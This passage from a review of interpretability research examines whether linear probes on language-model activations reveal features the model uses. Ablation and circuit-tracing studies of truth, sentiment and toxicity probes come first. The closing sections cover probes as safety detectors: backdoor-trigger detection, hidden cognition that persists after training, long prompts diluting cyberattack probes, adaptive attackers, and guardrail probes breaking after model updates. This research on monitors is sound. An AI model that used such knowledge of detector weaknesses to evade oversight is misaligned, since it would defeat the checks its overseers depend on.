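Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large groups that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and random groups 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals didn't simply break it. The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features).

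The table compares groups of 16 features, with results averaged over five random seeds. The features in the top row were selected for both their activity and their alignment, which favours those that contribute most to the probe's output.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
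| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient effect on the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The top row of the table suggests a narrower gap between what a probe reads and what the model uses than the paper's title implies. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row from the probe and the activations, without looking at the answer, and removing them flipped more answers than removing the shared features. As they acknowledge, alignment alone is a poor guide. A well-aligned feature contributes little if it is rarely or weakly active, just as the quiet directions in the birth-year probe had large weights but little influence on its predictions.

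Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use some of what this probe reads. It also brings the probe's output to zero, while removing the 16 shared features changes that output by only 5%. Most of the shared features' effect on the answer therefore probably comes through parts of the activations that the probe hardly reads. This means Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these features account for two thirds of the direction's effect doesn't quite follow.

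It is also unclear how much these features have to do with truth. In a test on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710. Removing the shared features changed 86 of those answers (12%) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (4%) to "True". The features push the model towards answering "True", but removing them doesn't make it more honest. Its answers were correct 40% of the time before the removal and 33% afterwards, while a model that always lied would score 0%.

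### The ridge penalty changes which features the probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues chose a truth probe that has no penalty to set. They had considered a logistic probe, but found that its most important features depended on the strength of the ridge penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at four strengths, from no penalty to a strong one. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 with the weakest penalty, 18 when the penalty was ten times stronger, and 4 when it was a hundred times stronger. (These counts follow from the overlap scores in the paper.)

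So a question such as "which features does the truth probe rely on?" has no single answer until someone fixes the penalty.

The method also works only if the autoencoder captures what the probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat on its tests. The autoencoder's rebuilt activations preserved only 26% of the probe's output. Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the rebuilt activations, but almost none on the original ones.

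### Separate circuits for the probe and the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asked which earlier features produce a probe's output. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and have features that rebuild the outputs of a transformer's nonlinear blocks. They found the answer's circuit by tracing back which features influenced the model's score for its next token, and the probe's circuit by doing the same for the probe's output. In each case they kept the features that explained 80% of the effect.

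They then removed the features found only in the probe's circuit, only in the answer's circuit, or in both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Each of the last three columns gives the probe's average output after one of these removals and, in brackets, the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Output before | Probe-only removed | Answer-only removed | Shared removed |
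|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, layer 14 | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Sentiment, layer 15 | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Reasoning, layer 9 | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Truthfulness, layer 1 | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Removing features that only the probe reads never changed the next token, while removing features that only drive the answer always changed it and had almost no effect on the probe. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing text are separable computations in a model.

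The percentages come from only four concepts with 50 prompts each, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. The truthfulness probe is barely better than guessing, and its circuit has only about 11 features of its own, so its results can't show how the model represents truth. Palit and colleagues chose each layer mainly by where the probe's output rises most steeply, rather than where the probe is most accurate. The sentiment probe is weak too. They describe the removal as reducing the size of its output, but the output went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero and has the opposite sign.

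The experiment's design also produces some of the separation. The answer's circuit consists of features that influence the model's score for that token, so removing hundreds of them should often change the answer. The tables include no comparison with removing random features. A feature in a later layer than the probe can't affect the probe, because computation runs only forwards. The answer circuits seem to include such features, since the one for truthfulness, with the probe at layer 1, has about 370 features, as many as the one for toxicity, with the probe at layer 14.

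The effect on the next token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses a feature. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the model's answer is about whether the statement is true, but in a film review, the next word may have little to do with whether the review is positive. The sentiment features could still affect less likely words, or text the model writes several sentences later.

Palit and colleagues have better probes for Gemma-2-2B, and their results differ between truth and sentiment. Removing the probe-only features took the sentiment probe's output from 28 to −12 but did not change the next token for any prompt. For truth, where the probe was 88% accurate, removing the probe-only features lowered the output from 42 to 30 and changed the next token for 25% of the prompts. Removing the shared features lowered the output to 3 and changed the next token for 67%. So in both studies,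 a good truth probe partly reads features that affect what the model writes.

### Whether a probe explains a mechanism

Researchers disagree about how much a successful probe shows. Barez and colleagues argue that probing alone doesn't explain a mechanism. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention with other methods.

The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues supports both halves of this advice. An AUROC of 0.98 did not show which features would change the answer, and selecting the features best aligned with the probe was a poor way to find them. But the best selection method in the comparison also used the probe, combined with the features' activity.

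Tracing a probe's circuit can also reveal that the probe detects something other than its label. Palit and colleagues trained their reasoning probe to separate questions that require several facts from questions that require one. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature appeared in the circuits of 71 prompts, all of them reasoning prompts. It responds to comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual", so the probe may partly detect the form of the question. Its 88% accuracy doesn't show this, because form and label are correlated in the data.

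### When decoding shows that the network did the work

A more optimistic argument relies on computational difficulty. Suppose a network receives the product $n$ of two large primes, and a linear probe can read from its activations the remainder when the smaller prime, $p$, is divided by 3, even for products the probe has never seen. The remainder of $n$ doesn't determine the remainder of $p$. Both 55 (5 × 11) and 91 (7 × 13) leave a remainder of 1, but 5 leaves 2 and 7 leaves 1. A probe that only adds up weighted activations can't factor large numbers, so the network must have done nearly all of the computation. The network may still have no use for the remainder, and the probe's direction may play no part in its answer.

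The theory of usable information from Xu and colleagues supports this reasoning, because in that theory computation can make a concept easier to read. The relevant measure is how much better a probe does with the activations than with the input alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this by fitting one probe to a baseline together with the representation, and another to the baseline with the representation replaced by zeros.

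Truth passes this test better than toxicity does. Take four statements that place Paris or Tokyo in France or Japan. A statement is true when the city and country match (the product example from the first section), so a linear probe that sees only which words are present gets at most 75% right. If a probe on the activations succeeds on such statements, the network must have combined the city with the country. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe read truth from the activations in this way while only 40% of the model's answers were correct, which is decent evidence that the model had computed more than its answers showed. Detecting toxicity requires much less computation. Palit and colleagues found that first-layer features for insults and swear words already explain much of the probe's output.

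The argument fails when the task only looks difficult. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B add or subtract two digits. Just before the model wrote the result, probes could read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so if the activations have a separate code for each pair, a linear probe can assign any value to each code, whether or not the network has computed that value. A probe can't do this for products of large primes, because there are too many of them.

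An untrained network is a useful check here as well. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes transformers that follow a chain of several steps through a permutation, a rule that sends each item to another. In looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, the steps became decodable in the right order, while probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance. This contrast is much better evidence of computation than high probe accuracy alone.

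Even when a network computes a concept, it may not use the result where the probe finds it. Shalev Merin also asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country. The model has to identify the country but never writes it. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the activations there had no effect on the answer. At the city's token, swapping only the directions for the country changed the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did.

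A partly successful probe is harder to interpret. In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a researcher fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to use the word "surprise" when a user's profile met a condition that combined facts such as gender, employment and education. A linear probe could tell whether a profile met the condition with 74% accuracy before this training, presumably because single facts correlate with it, and with 100% accuracy afterwards. The researcher then trained the model to stop using the word this way. The behaviour disappeared after about 200 examples, but the probe was still about 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate after 10,000 examples. The network evidently kept something related to the condition that no longer affected its answers. The researcher concedes that it is unclear whether the network still computed the full condition or only parts of it.

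### Probes as detectors

If a probe is only used to flag a problem, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the feature the probe reads. Barez and colleagues accept this use, and cite a probe that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a planted trigger would make a model misbehave. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that using a probe only as a classifier, without ever using its direction, isn't interpretability in the relevant sense. A probe used this way should be judged like any other classifier, by its errors on new data.

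The two feature-level studies show why it can still help to know which features a detector reads. The logistic truth probes had nearly the same accuracy at every penalty, but relied on different features and could fail on different inputs. The reasoning probe might miss a difficult question that doesn't compare two options. Both problems can occur whether or not the model uses the features.

Restricting a probe to a few interpretable features doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. The Google DeepMind team whose work Marks was commenting on trained probes to detect harmful requests in the same Gemma model, also at layer 20. Ordinary linear probes remained almost perfect on new datasets that disguised the requests in new ways. Probes limited to a few sparse-autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar data but worse on the new data, although the team had expected this form of regularisation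 to help. The team did use the features to notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, which they then corrected.

Longer prompts can also defeat a detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The simplest one averages a linear score over all tokens. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 30 tokens the average is +1, but in one of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, because the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped, but probes also needed varied training data, and attackers who adapted to them remained a problem. Google uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. In the tests, a probe backed by a language model for uncertain prompts, fewer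 than 10% of the total, missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

A probe also has to outperform signals that are easier to obtain. In *Detection Without Correction*, the model's confidence in its own output detected false answers about as well as the probe, or better, in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could warn of a false answer before the model had written anything.

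Finally, AUROC doesn't measure how a detector performs at the threshold it uses. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above 2.33. The false-alarm rate is 1%. If an update to the model raises every score by 1, the rate rises to 9%, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts hasn't changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that checks on ranking miss most of the updates that damage a detector in practice. Estimating the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold, on a trusted set of harmless prompts, catches most of them.
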